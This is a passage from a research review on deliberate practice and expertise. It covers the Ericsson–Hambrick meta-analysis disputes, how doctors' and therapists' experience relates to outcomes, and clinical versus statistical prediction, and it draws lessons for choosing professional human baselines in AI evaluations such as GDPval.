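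The difference could be due to bias in the Berlin interviews or to chance, since each group had only ten violinists. Macnamara and Maitra also suggest that their violinists may have been more advanced, because they averaged 8.4 successful competition entries, compared with 1.2 in Berlin. Practice may be less useful for telling violinists apart at a higher level. Whichever explanation is right, hours of practice separate more and less committed students much better than they separate future soloists from very good violinists.

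### Whether a teacher must design the practice

The 1993 article describes deliberate practice as activities that a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons. But the Berlin interviewers asked only about solitary practice, regardless of who had designed it. This mismatch led to a long dispute over which studies test the theory.

Ericsson and Harwell now define deliberate practice by four criteria: a well-qualified teacher trains the person individually, the learner can form a mental picture of the goal, the teacher suggests an activity that gives immediate feedback, and the learner can make repeated, revised attempts. Purposeful practice is also individual and has a goal, but it lacks regular guidance from such a teacher. An example is a chess player studying alone, using positions from books. Naive practice is simply doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends or working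 at one's job.

Ericsson introduced the terms "purposeful" and "naive" practice in his popular book *Peak*, long after the original theory. Before that, he sometimes used "deliberate practice" more broadly, writing in 1998 that it included training designed by a teacher "or the performers themselves". Hambrick and colleagues list studies of chess, darts, Scrabble and spelling competitions, some of them his own, that he first cited as evidence for deliberate practice and later rejected for not measuring it. In *Peak*'s terms, the chess and Scrabble players had done purposeful practice. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), Ericsson denied having changed the criteria and argued that only the understanding of a complex concept had improved.

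The wording matters less if deliberate and purposeful practice work equally well, and researchers have found no clear difference so far. The Cleveland violinists separately estimated how much of their practice a teacher had designed. The amount of teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance between groups, compared with 26% for time spent practicing alone, and the violinists rated it as slightly less useful. Ericsson and Harwell found average correlations with performance of 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for purposeful practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

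This is a weak test of whether teachers matter. Every violinist in the Cleveland study had at least three teachers, and an exercise a student chose at 17 may have come from a lesson at 12. Few people can remember which of their practice hours at age ten followed a teacher's plan. Even so, those who claim that practice must be designed by a teacher to be most effective still need to provide evidence for it.

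### Pooling the studies

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into an average. Macnamara et al. searched for every study that reported both accumulated practice and a measure of performance, and found 88 studies with 157 correlations and 11,135 participants. They defined deliberate practice broadly, as structured activities created to improve performance, whether a teacher or the performer designed them.

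Nearly all the correlations between deliberate practice and performance were positive. They averaged 0.35, so practice accounted for 12% of the variance in performance. The share was 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and under 1% in professions. *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) later changed these figures slightly and raised the overall share to 14%.

The education figure is weak evidence about expertise because most of these studies compared university students' hours of study with their grades. A student who already knows the material can get a good grade with little work, which hides any benefit of studying.

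The figure for professions is also much weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from seven correlations covering 321 people in computer programming, military flying, soccer refereeing and insurance sales. Professional musicians and athletes count under music and sports, and the sample includes no doctors, lawyers or accountants. The studies also measured different things, such as how pilots handled an emergency and whether referees made correct calls in test scenarios. At least one study of professionals used a rating. Ericsson and Harwell note that the researchers who studied the referees considered most of the practice hours they counted irrelevant to making accurate calls.

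The average correlation for professions was 0.05, and its published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.25. Practice could therefore explain up to about 6% of the variance in these jobs, or more if better studies measured the right kind of practice. Macnamara et al. acknowledge that deliberate practice may be poorly defined in professions and that people may have brought different amounts of knowledge to the job.

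Ericsson and Harwell re-examined the same 157 correlations. They kept only those where performance was reproducibly superior in a recognised field, the practice aimed to improve that particular performance, and people practised alone or under individual supervision. The first criterion removed course grades and coaches' ratings. The second removed studies that related a soloist's practice to sight-reading, which is playing an unfamiliar piece without preparation. The third removed team training. Only 14 correlations remained. They averaged 0.54, which means practice explained 29% of the variance in performance.

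The table shows the share of variance explained in each field, with the number of correlations that Ericsson and Harwell kept.

| Field | Macnamara et al. | After the correction | Ericsson and Harwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 25% (5) |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 50% (3) |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 34% (5) |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 10% (1) |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | none kept |
| All fields | 12% | 14% | 29% (14) |

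About half of the overall rise from 14% to 29% comes from the change in the mix of fields. Education supplied about a third of the original correlations but only one of the 14, and applying the corrected figure for each field to the new mix gives an overall share of about 21%. The stricter criteria made no difference in games and a large difference in music, but the music result rests on only three correlations. Macnamara et al. had also analyzed solitary practice alone, which left the figures for games, music and sports at 22% to 23%.

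Hambrick and colleagues object that the criteria changed again. In 2014, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, some because they didn't show that a teacher supervised most of the practice. Seven of the eight correlations that he and Harwell classified as deliberate practice in 2019 came from studies he had rejected. This is a serious complaint, because a researcher who knows the results can choose criteria that favour them, even without meaning to. But many of the exclusions are reasonable in themselves, since hours spent in lectures, for example, are a poor test of a theory about violin practice.

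### Correcting for unreliable measures

To correct for unreliable measures, researchers reverse the earlier formula and divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice estimates and 0.8 for performance measures. The product is 0.48 and its square root is about 0.69. Dividing 0.54 by 0.69 gives about 0.78, and squaring that gives 61%.

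The correction more than doubles the variance explained, so the result depends heavily on the two assumed reliabilities. Hambrick and colleagues recalculated it with other values and found that practice explains 36% of the variance if both reliabilities are 0.9, 46% if both are 0.8, and 81% if both are 0.6. If the performance measure has a reliability of 0.8, practice explains more than half the variance only if the practice estimates have a reliability below about 0.73.

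Ericsson's earlier statements fall on both sides of that line. Hambrick and colleagues quote him as saying that lifetime practice estimates have a reliability between 0.7 and 0.8, and a paper he co-wrote gives 0.8 or more. But these figures mostly describe how consistently people repeat their estimates, and a person can repeat the same wrong number. Ericsson and Harwell instead emphasise comparisons with other records. Weekly estimates correlated at 0.74 with diaries in Berlin and at 0.60 in a study of chess players, and athletes' estimates correlated at 0.59 with their parents'. When some athletes estimated their past practice twice, their answers agreed well only for the most recent five years.

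Even comparison with diaries does not settle how reliable the practice estimates are. If a one-week diary measures usual practice perfectly, the reliability of the estimates is the square of their correlation with the diary, so a correlation of 0.74 implies a reliability of 0.55. If the diary is as noisy as the estimates, their reliability is 0.74. An assumed reliability of 0.6 is within this range, and memories of childhood are probably less reliable than estimates for the current week.

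A single reliability value for performance is harder to defend. Ericsson and Harwell cite reliabilities of 0.95 for chess masters' ratings and around 0.6 for those of average players. They also cite 0.53 for amateur golfers over 18 holes, and 0.93 for cross-country skiers but 0.36 for triathletes within a season. A correction that used the right figure for each study could be larger or smaller than theirs.

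The formula also assumes that errors are random. If successful musicians exaggerate their past practice more than unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they believe hard work made them successful, their errors will raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it. The correction would then increase a correlation that was already too high.

There is some reason to worry that biased recall inflates estimates of how much practice explains. Macnamara et al. found that practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past, 12% in those that used questionnaires and only 5% in those that recorded practice as it happened. If random errors of memory were the main problem, the recorded hours should have produced the highest figure. But the recording studies may also have covered other fields and shorter periods, so the comparison is inconclusive.

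### How the range of people changes the answer

A correlation also depends on who is in the sample, because of what statisticians call range restriction. If everyone has similar skill, there are few differences for practice to explain, so the correlation is lower even if practice is just as useful.

Suppose practice and performance correlate at r across a whole population, and the standard deviation of performance in a group selected for high performance is u times the population's. Under the usual assumptions, the correlation within the group is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). If r is 0.54 and u is 0.5, the correlation drops to about 0.31, and the variance explained falls from 29% to 9%.

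When Ericsson and colleagues analysed the Berlin pianists in 1993, with students and amateurs together, they got the second highest of the 157 correlations in the meta-analysis. Krampe and Ericsson's 1996 study included the same pianists but analysed the experts and amateurs separately, and those correlations ranked 155th and 130th. Ericsson and Harwell add that the task had to be easy enough for amateurs, which would also have left the experts little room to differ.

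Comparing only extreme groups, such as professionals and beginners, has the opposite effect and makes practice look more important than it is across the whole range of skill. Macnamara et al. found that practice explained 26% of the variance in studies that measured performance by group membership, but only 8% in those that used standardised objective scores, such as chess ratings.

In a later meta-analysis of sports, Macnamara and her co-authors found that practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes. Ericsson and Harwell attribute this to range restriction, which would have to be severe. Performance among elite athletes would have to vary about a fifth as much as in the mixed samples to reduce the overall figure for sports from 20% to 1%. That's possible, since everyone in an Olympic final is very fast. But Ericsson and colleagues claimed in 1993 that practice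 is closely related to differences "even among elite performers", and range restriction is a reason to expect a weak relationship in data on that group.

Range restriction probably also affects studies of professions, because employers and licensing bodies have already excluded many people who would do the work badly. A correlation near zero among working pilots therefore doesn't mean that training pilots is useless. If every student at a music school practised for exactly 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could play the violin without it. The meta-analyses measure how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much practice improves one person.

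### Ability, starting age and genes

Even after the most generous correction, some of the variance remains unexplained. Hambrick and colleagues argue that practice is one of several causes, alongside cognitive ability, starting age, personality and genes. The unexplained share doesn't measure talent alone, because it also includes the effects of luck and of the quality of practice and teaching.

Working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, may explain some of the differences in performance that practice doesn't. In a study of pianists that Macnamara et al. cite, those with greater capacity were better at sight-reading than others with the same amount of practice. The advantage was as large for people with thousands of hours of practice as for beginners. Ericsson and Harwell exclude this result because most pianists train to perform prepared pieces rather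 than to sight-read. In another study they describe, hours spent accompanying other musicians correlated at 0.63 with sight-reading, compared with 0.32 for hours of solo practice. Practice evidently needs to be specific to the skill, but that doesn't explain why working memory also helped.

Intelligence seems to matter most when people start learning a skill. Ericsson and Harwell cite a meta-analysis in which cognitive ability correlated substantially with chess skill among beginners and weaker players, but not reliably among strong ones. They conclude that acquired knowledge gradually replaces general ability. But range restriction could produce the same pattern if people need above-average ability to become strong players. If Ericsson uses range restriction to explain weak correlations for practice among elite performers, he has to consider it for intelligence too.

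Unreliable measures also affect estimates for ability. Ericsson and colleagues reported in 1993 that aptitude tests correlate at only about 0.2 with success at work. They also cited an analysis that corrected for range restriction and unreliable performance measures and found a correlation of 0.5 between cognitive ability and early job performance. Anyone who accepts the 61% figure for practice should compare it with corrected figures for ability.

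Starting age is also hard to separate from practice. Ericsson and colleagues argued that early starters do better simply because they accumulate more hours. Two later studies found that chess players who started younger had higher ratings even after the researchers adjusted for practice. That may point to a period in childhood when people learn complex skills more easily. But the practice estimates were imperfect, so adjusting for them removes only part of the effect of practice. If early starters had practised more than their estimates showed, starting age would seem to matter even if hours were all that counted.

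Evidence on genes comes mainly from twin studies. Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. In a study of over 10,000 twins, the heritability estimates for scores on a test of musical ability were 40% to 70%. Ericsson and Harwell fairly object that few of these twins were professional musicians, so the result may not apply to experts. They also note that researchers have found no single gene that explains even a few per cent of the variance in athletic traits. This objection is weak, because many strongly heritable traits, including height, depend on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect.

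Genes may also affect practice itself. A child who improves quickly is more likely to enjoy lessons, attract a good teacher and keep going. The psychologist Robert Sternberg similarly suggested in 1996 that practice may correlate with success because people stop doing what they do badly. Some of the variance that studies attribute to practice would then also belong to ability, and adding separate percentages for the two would count it twice. Practice histories can't separate these causes because researchers don't randomly assign children to different amounts of practice.

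### Hours as a measure of skill

Both sides agree that people need extended practice to become experts and that it can improve performance enormously. Ericsson and Harwell also reject the idea that total hours alone can capture the effects of practice. When researchers filmed children aged seven to nine practising music alone, the children mostly played a piece through a few times without noticing their mistakes, and barely improved.

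Practice later in a career can also serve to maintain skill rather than improve it. In Krampe and Ericsson's study, older expert pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for the young experts. Yet the older pianists who had kept up their practice only matched the young experts on musical tasks. Much of the older group's practice had gone into maintaining their skill, and some of it may have offset the effects of age. Their practice over the last ten years predicted their performance better than their lifetime total did.

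Practice hours are a crude way to identify the most skilled people, even in the fields where they predict performance best. With a correlation of 0.54 and normal distributions, only about 35 of every 100 people in the top tenth for practice would also be in the top tenth for performance. With the correlation of 0.05 found in professions, about 12 would be, compared with 10 by chance.

The professionals whose work OpenAI used as its human baseline averaged 14 years of experience. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 28,000 hours, nearly three times Gladwell's 10,000. But Ericsson and Harwell would count most of those hours as naive practice rather than deliberate practice, and their re-analysis contains no usable correlation between practice and performance for any profession.

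## Experience and results in working professionals

Most of the evidence on whether people get better at a job by doing it for longer comes from medicine, because hospitals and insurers routinely record what doctors do and what happens to their patients. Researchers can use these records to test the effect of experience more directly than they can with practice histories, which explained under 1% of the differences in performance between professionals.

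### Years in practice and quality of care

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 59 articles that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. The articles contained 62 evaluations, each covering one group of outcomes. In 32 of these (52%), doctors with more experience did worse on every outcome. In another 13 (21%), they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen evaluations found no relation, and two found that performance rose and then fell with experience. One found that more experienced doctors did better on some outcomes, and only one found that they did better on all of them. That last evaluation relied on 422 primary care doctors' own reports of whether they advised patients to exercise, which is a simple task.

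The results were most consistent for knowledge, where all 12 studies found that more experienced doctors knew less. Among 289 internists (specialists in adult medicine), the correlation between exam scores and years since certification was −0.3, so years since certification accounted for 9% of the variance in scores. Another study asked 1,211 doctors about heart attack treatments after clinical trials had settled whether they worked. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which the trials had discredited.

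Only seven of the studies measured what happened to patients, and three of those found no relation with experience. The strongest of the seven covered 39,007 heart attack patients and 4,546 doctors. Mortality rose 0.5% for every year since the doctor graduated, after adjusting for the patient's risk, the hospital, the doctor's specialty and the number of patients the doctor saw. If that is a relative increase, a death rate of 10% would become about 11% for a doctor who graduated 20 years earlier. The standard error was 0.27%, so the true effect could be close to zero.

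Choudhry and colleagues counted results instead of averaging them, because the studies used too many different measures. Their 52% therefore measures how often researchers found a decline, not how large it was. The figure may also be too high. Most of the studies included experience only as one of several background characteristics, and researchers who find no relation with such a characteristic may not report that result.

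### Surgery and medical care

In *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, Ajmi and Aase (2021) reviewed 52 later studies, published between June 2004 and November 2020, and got a very different count. Of 63 evaluations, 43% found that more experience went with better care on at least some outcomes, 35% found no relation, and 22% found that it went with worse care. They concluded that there was no clear overall association.

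The two reviews measured different things, so their results could differ even if doctors had not changed. Choudhry and colleagues mostly reviewed studies of doctors' knowledge and whether they followed guidelines. Ajmi and Aase included more studies of complications, costs, waiting times and patient satisfaction, and accepted the number of cases a doctor had treated as a measure of experience. They also didn't formally rate the quality of the studies.

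Their clearest finding was on safety, where six of 11 studies found safer care from more experienced doctors and none found the opposite. Four of those six covered only surgical patients. In a large study of births, complication rates fell by 0.21% for each year of the doctor's first decade in practice, 0.11% in the second and 0.05% in the third. Experience can also help very early in a career. In a review of 829 emergency cases that had gone badly, doctors with at least 18 months' experience were about a third less likely to have made an error of judgement.

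*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies with 7.3 million patients and reports results for surgeons separately from other doctors. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, although the results for deaths linked to the operation itself were inconsistent. In some studies, younger surgeons also had more complications. In non-surgical care, patients of younger doctors had lower mortality, but only three studies covered this. Heybati and colleagues judged seven of the 17 studies to be at severe or critical risk of bias, and the age at which a surgeon counted as "older" ranged from 45 to 65.

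Feedback may explain part of this difference. Surgeons often find out within hours or days that an operation has gone wrong, while a physician who prescribes an outdated drug seldom learns that a newer one would have saved the patient. But there are exceptions on both sides. In one of the older studies, of 275 heart surgeons and 83,547 patients, death rates were higher among patients whose surgeons had more years in practice (a correlation of 0.22). And in a study of 66,933 emergency admissions, patients of doctors with more than 20 years' experience were less likely to die within 30 days, but only if they were high-risk. That fits Ericsson's argument that differences between doctors show up in difficult cases.

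### Following the same psychotherapists

Most of these studies compare younger and older doctors at one point in time, and the two groups differ in more than experience. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues instead followed 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre, using 18 years of records on 6,591 patients. Before each session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their distress, relationships and daily functioning. The centre assigned most patients to whichever therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists didn't systematically get the harder cases.

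Therapy worked well overall, with patients improving by an average of 0.94 standard deviations. But the average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of a therapist's experience, or about one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients each year. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' initial distress, the length of treatment and the therapist's caseload. It also appeared when they measured experience by number of patients instead of years.

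A decline of 0.012 a year is small for a patient, but therapists also differed little from one another. The standard deviation between therapists was about 0.11, which is roughly what a therapist declining at the average rate would lose in a decade. However, few therapists had close to a decade of data, and half had less than 2.6 years.

Goldberg and colleagues also report that 39% of the therapists improved. Many of the therapists had treated fewer than 20 patients, so a few lucky or unlucky cases could easily change an individual's trend. The study's main statistical model accounts for this, and its estimates imply that only about 24% were truly improving, if the trends are normally distributed. Therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients beyond the second session. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most felt that they had developed over their careers.

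Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in Germany in *Does practice really make perfect?*. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, reports that they found largely no association between experience and outcome. The decline may therefore be specific to the American centre, but neither study found that therapists generally improved.

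Closely supervised trainees may be an exception. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes a 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan of 45 trainees and 192 clients. Supervisors met the trainees every week and reviewed recordings of their sessions. Clients were less distressed when their trainee had more hours of supervised experience, with a small to moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But trainees didn't get better results with later clients than with earlier ones. Treatment averaged about 60 sessions, and trainees gained hours over the same months in which their clients recovered, so some of the apparent benefit of experience may come from the therapy itself.

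Role-plays come closer to the representative tasks that Ericsson recommended, because every therapist faces the same situation. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, 22 of 29 practising therapists (76%) reached the threshold for competence in standardised role-plays. Across all 29, scores correlated at −0.33 with years of experience. With so few therapists, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.04, so the result is compatible with a substantial decline with experience, no relation, or at most a very slight improvement.

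### Nurses, programmers and auditors

The evidence on nurses is thin. *Establishing Psychometric Properties of the Modified Barriers Experienced in Providing Healthcare Instrument* cites research in which nurses with more years of experience didn't get better results in managing pain. *Quality of Care during Neonatal Resuscitation in Kakamega County General Hospital, Kenya* found that experience did help when staff, including nurses and midwives, were observed resuscitating newborns. Those with one to five years in maternity care were better than those with less than a year at drying and stimulating the baby and at keeping its airway open. Staff with more than five years also did better than the beginners, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they did better than the group with one to five years.

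Results are similar outside medicine. In his 2006 handbook chapter, Ericsson cites studies in which software designers with extensive experience weren't consistently better at tasks researchers set them. They may still have had a modest advantage, and a short test can't capture everything a programmer learns by maintaining a large system for years. Ericsson also cites research on auditors, whose evaluations became less accurate and less consistent the longer they had worked since their formal training. He reports the same decline for general physicians diagnosing from heart sounds and X-rays.

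### How improvement stops

Ericsson attributes the lack of improvement to how people learn ordinary skills. Beginners have to concentrate on what the task requires and avoiding gross mistakes. With experience, they make fewer noticeable mistakes and need to concentrate less, until they can do the task almost automatically. For everyday skills such as driving or typing, people usually reach an acceptable level in less than 50 hours. Professionals need months to become proficient and often years before they can work independently, but Ericsson argues that most then stay at the same average level for the rest of their careers.

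Automatic performance saves effort but makes a skill harder to change. A driver who no longer thinks about changing gear will find it hard to alter how he does it. In Ericsson's account, people who become experts prevent this by continually working on things they can't yet do well, which keeps their attention on the details of their performance. If they give up that training, their performance also becomes automatic and stops improving, which psychologists often call arrested development.

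The best early evidence comes from telegraphy. In the 1890s, William Bryan and Noble Harter found that people learning Morse code went through long periods without improvement and had to reorganise their skill to get past them. Ericsson and colleagues add that a later researcher avoided these plateaus by using better training methods. The plateaus therefore depended on how people trained rather than on a fixed limit to their ability.

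If Ericsson is right, professionals should improve quickly at first and then level off. The Kenyan results and those for emergency doctors fit that pattern. A study of 454 doctors in Hawaii also found the best care among those with 6 to 15 years in practice. The births study fits less well, because doctors were still improving in their third decade, though slowly. Automaticity alone predicts a plateau, so it doesn't explain why older doctors did worse than younger ones in so many studies.

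Ericsson's theory predicts that professionals who keep working on their skills get better results. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow and Miller, 2015) found some support for this among 17 therapists with 1,632 clients. Years of experience didn't predict how well clients did, but the time therapists spent improving their skills did. FORRT's *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists* lists a 2022 replication by Janse and colleagues as failed, because therapists' total time on learning activities didn't predict clients' outcomes. Total time is a crude measure, since it can include lectures and reading as well as work on specific weaknesses. But the original finding rests on only 17 people, so studies of therapists give this prediction little support.

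### Outdated knowledge, case mix and volume

Choudhry and colleagues think outdated knowledge is the most plausible reason for the decline among doctors. Doctors acquire a "toolkit" during training and may not update it regularly. A doctor who treated heart attacks in 1994 exactly as in 1980 would have fallen behind the evidence without losing any skill. This explanation fits the knowledge studies very well. It can also explain why surgeons do better, since manual skill goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of which drugs are recommended. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* adds a possible mechanism. Older physicians were worse at judging research abstracts, which could make it harder for them to tell which new findings to trust.

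Ericsson's account and the toolkit explanation are compatible. A doctor who works on autopilot has little reason to look for a better treatment, and both explanations imply that experience is worth more when people keep learning. They differ on the professions in which performance should decline. Outdated knowledge matters most where recommended practice changes quickly, while automaticity can affect performance even in a job that stays the same for decades.

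Doctors of different ages also trained at different times. Medical schools may have chosen students differently in 1970 and 2000, and taught them different things. A comparison of 60-year-olds with 35-year-olds in the same year can't separate the effects of 25 years' work from those of a different education. And if surgeons with poor results stop operating early, the older surgeons who remain will look better even if no individual surgeon has improved. Goldberg and colleagues avoided these problems by following the same therapists over time, but a therapist's experience always increases together with the calendar year. If students at the university became harder to treat over the years, in ways the questionnaire didn't measure, the therapists would seem to have got worse.

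Case mix, the kind of patients a doctor treats, can distort comparisons in either direction. A study of 28,895 physicians, described in HealthDay's *More Senior Physicians See Fewer Underserved Patients*, found that senior doctors had fewer patients from disadvantaged groups. Such patients often do worse for reasons unrelated to the doctor, so this would make experienced doctors look better than they are. A hospital that gives its most difficult operations to its most senior surgeons would make them look worse. Researchers adjust for differences between patients, but only those in the records. In the 2005 review, adjustment made little difference among studies of whether doctors followed standards of care. Of the studies that adjusted for patients' characteristics, 71% found at least a partial decline, compared with 74% of those that didn't.

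The number of cases may matter more than the number of years. Of two surgeons with 20 years of experience, one may have done 500 operations and the other 5,000. Ajmi and Aase describe a study of 356 heart specialists and 145,247 procedures in which patients of doctors with larger caseloads had lower mortality, while the doctors' years since medical school made no difference. Among 3,766 chest surgery patients, however, those whose surgeons were over 45 had lower mortality regardless of the surgeon's caseload. Caseload explains some of the benefit of experience, but probably not all of it.

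Extra cases also seem to help most at the beginning. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* tested 263 Japanese trainee doctors on five written cases. Quality of care rose rapidly over the first 100 to 200 patients they had treated and then levelled off. The study tested each trainee only once, so those who had seen more patients may also have differed in other ways.

### Working below one's best

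Experienced people may also perform at an average level because nothing in their job encourages them to do better. For example, a group of typesetters improved by 58% to 97% under a bonus scheme. These figures are third-hand, because Ericsson and colleagues took them from a 1922 account of another researcher's study.

In a study from 1896, experienced typesetters increased their output by up to 25% simply through continued testing. Extra effort alone would probably have raised their output within days, but they improved gradually, which suggests that they also learned.

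Other early studies suggest that the typesetters weren't unusual. The psychologist Edward Thorndike observed in 1921 that clerks who had added numbers every day for years worked far more slowly than they could when they tried their best. He thought this was because people have too many other things to improve, don't know how to practise, or don't care enough about getting better. Experienced Morse operators also became much faster when promotion required it.

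The studies cover only simple jobs that reward speed and have easily counted output, so they don't show how far better incentives would improve a professional's judgement. A bonus might get a lawyer to draft contracts faster without making them better, and could make them worse if the lawyer took less care.

### Experienced professionals as a human baseline

An AI developer who recruits people by years of service, as OpenAI did for *GDPval*, will mostly get competent professionals, but their skill will vary, and years of service are a poor guide to who is better. Some recruits may not even be competent, since about a quarter of the practising therapists in the role-play study fell below the threshold.

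Recruiting more experienced professionals could make a baseline easier to beat. Suppose a developer tests a medical model on current treatment guidelines. Internists who qualified 25 years ago would probably score lower than those who qualified five years ago, so the model could "outperform experienced physicians" partly because the developer had asked for more experience. On a surgical task, the more senior panel would probably be harder to beat. The developer can't know whether more experience will raise or lower the baseline without testing the recruits.

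The developer is likely to learn more from a direct test of skill or knowledge. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 internists and 898,365 older patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a knowledge assessment were less likely to receive tests and treatments that bring little benefit. The study links scores to what doctors did at work, though it can't prove that knowledge caused the difference.

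Years of service are most useful for excluding beginners. A developer comparing AI with professionals has good reason to reject an emergency doctor with three months' experience or a midwife in her first year. The evidence gives much less reason to prefer someone with 20 years' experience to someone with eight, except perhaps in surgery and similar practical work.

The developer also has to consider how hard the recruits try. Suppose a typesetter normally sets 100 lines an hour and a machine sets 130. After 20 weeks under a bonus scheme like the one in the study, the same typesetter would set between 158 and 197 lines an hour, well above the machine's rate. Similarly, a professional who receives a flat fee for a test task, with no reward or penalty for how well they do it, may set a much lower baseline than they could reach.

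## Expert judgement, agreement and consistency

Many professionals are paid for judgements that are hard to check. A psychologist who recommends one job applicant over another never learns how the rejected one would have done, whereas a hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients die. To test such judgements, researchers collect experts' predictions, wait for the outcomes and compare the experts with a simple alternative, such as an equation.

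### Clinical and statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist and practising therapist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner would break parole. The clinicians were more accurate in at most one study.

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compared clinical and mechanical prediction across 136 studies. In the clinical method, a person considers the information informally and may discuss it with colleagues, while in the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the prediction. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, about as accurate in another 64, and less accurate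 in eight. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and other colleagues found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average, and its advantage remained regardless of the judges' experience.

Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, describe a typical study by Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel. Psychologists with doctorates at an international consulting firm predicted how well job candidates would perform. Their predictions correlated at 0.15 with the candidates' later performance evaluations, while those of a regression equation correlated at 0.32. The psychologists' predictions explained about 2% of the variance and the equation's about 10%. The comparison somewhat favours the equation, because 0.32 measures its fit to the data used to set its weights, and it would predict less well for new candidates. The evaluations are also a weak measure of skill, since supervisors'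 ratings can agree poorly with hands-on tests, as they did for American soldiers.

More information doesn't necessarily help people predict. In another study that Waters and Gobet describe, trained counsellors predicted students' grades from a 45-minute interview, school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. An equation that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate.

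Waters and Gobet suggest that experts may try to be too clever, combining facts in complicated ways that seldom match how the world works. Experts are also "noisy", giving different answers to the same information on different occasions. Yu and Kuncel's study supports the second explanation, because most of the equations they tried with randomly chosen weights also beat the psychologists. Random weights don't reflect which qualities matter most, but the equation applies the same weights to every candidate.

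Meehl also described the best case for human judgement. An equation might predict from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. If experts overruled formulas only in such cases, they would be more accurate than the formulas. Experts usually aren't more accurate, so they must also overrule formulas in many cases where the formula was right.

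These studies cover a narrow kind of work. Someone still has to decide which outcome to predict, collect past cases and often supply the ratings that go into the equation. But the studies do suggest a simple check on claims about AI. A language model that predicts better than professionals may do no better than a two-variable equation, so a developer who compares the model with professionals should also test the equation.

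### Knowing more without predicting better

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, asked how experts can know so much and predict so badly. They reviewed fields in which people predict a complicated outcome from observable facts. Hambrick (1998) lists university admissions, clinical assessment and criminal reoffending among these fields. Camerer and Johnson concluded that the experts know more than novices and look for information more selectively, but that their predictions are little better than those of novices and usually worse than those of simple equations.

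A 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn shows how this can happen. Pathologists, including a leading authority on Hodgkin's disease, examined biopsy slides from patients at a time when the disease was always fatal. They rated individual features of each slide and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined the same doctors' ratings of the individual features did. The pathologists could identify the features that mattered, which a novice couldn't have done, but they were bad at combining them into a forecast.

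Researchers have also built equations that imitate a particular expert. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg did this for 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from a personality test. Most of the equations were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Such an equation contains only the expert's own policy, so its advantage must come from applying that policy consistently.

### Political experts' forecasts

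In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected more than 80,000 forecasts from them.

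The project ran for almost 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that Tetlock usually gave experts three possible outcomes and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

Someone who knows nothing can give each of the three outcomes a one-third chance, a strategy Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. The specialists were barely more accurate than this strategy and less accurate than simple extrapolations of recent trends. They were about as accurate outside their specialism as within it, but they comfortably beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. It therefore seems that knowledge improved accuracy up to roughly the level of an attentive newspaper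 reader and that further knowledge added little.

These averages hide differences between experts and between questions. Tetlock's "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions, did better than his "hedgehogs", who explained events through one big theory. The Journal of Accountancy reports that forecasters whom the media sought out did worse than their less prominent colleagues because, Tetlock thought, they made more exaggerated forecasts. Accuracy also fell towards chance as forecasts extended several years ahead.

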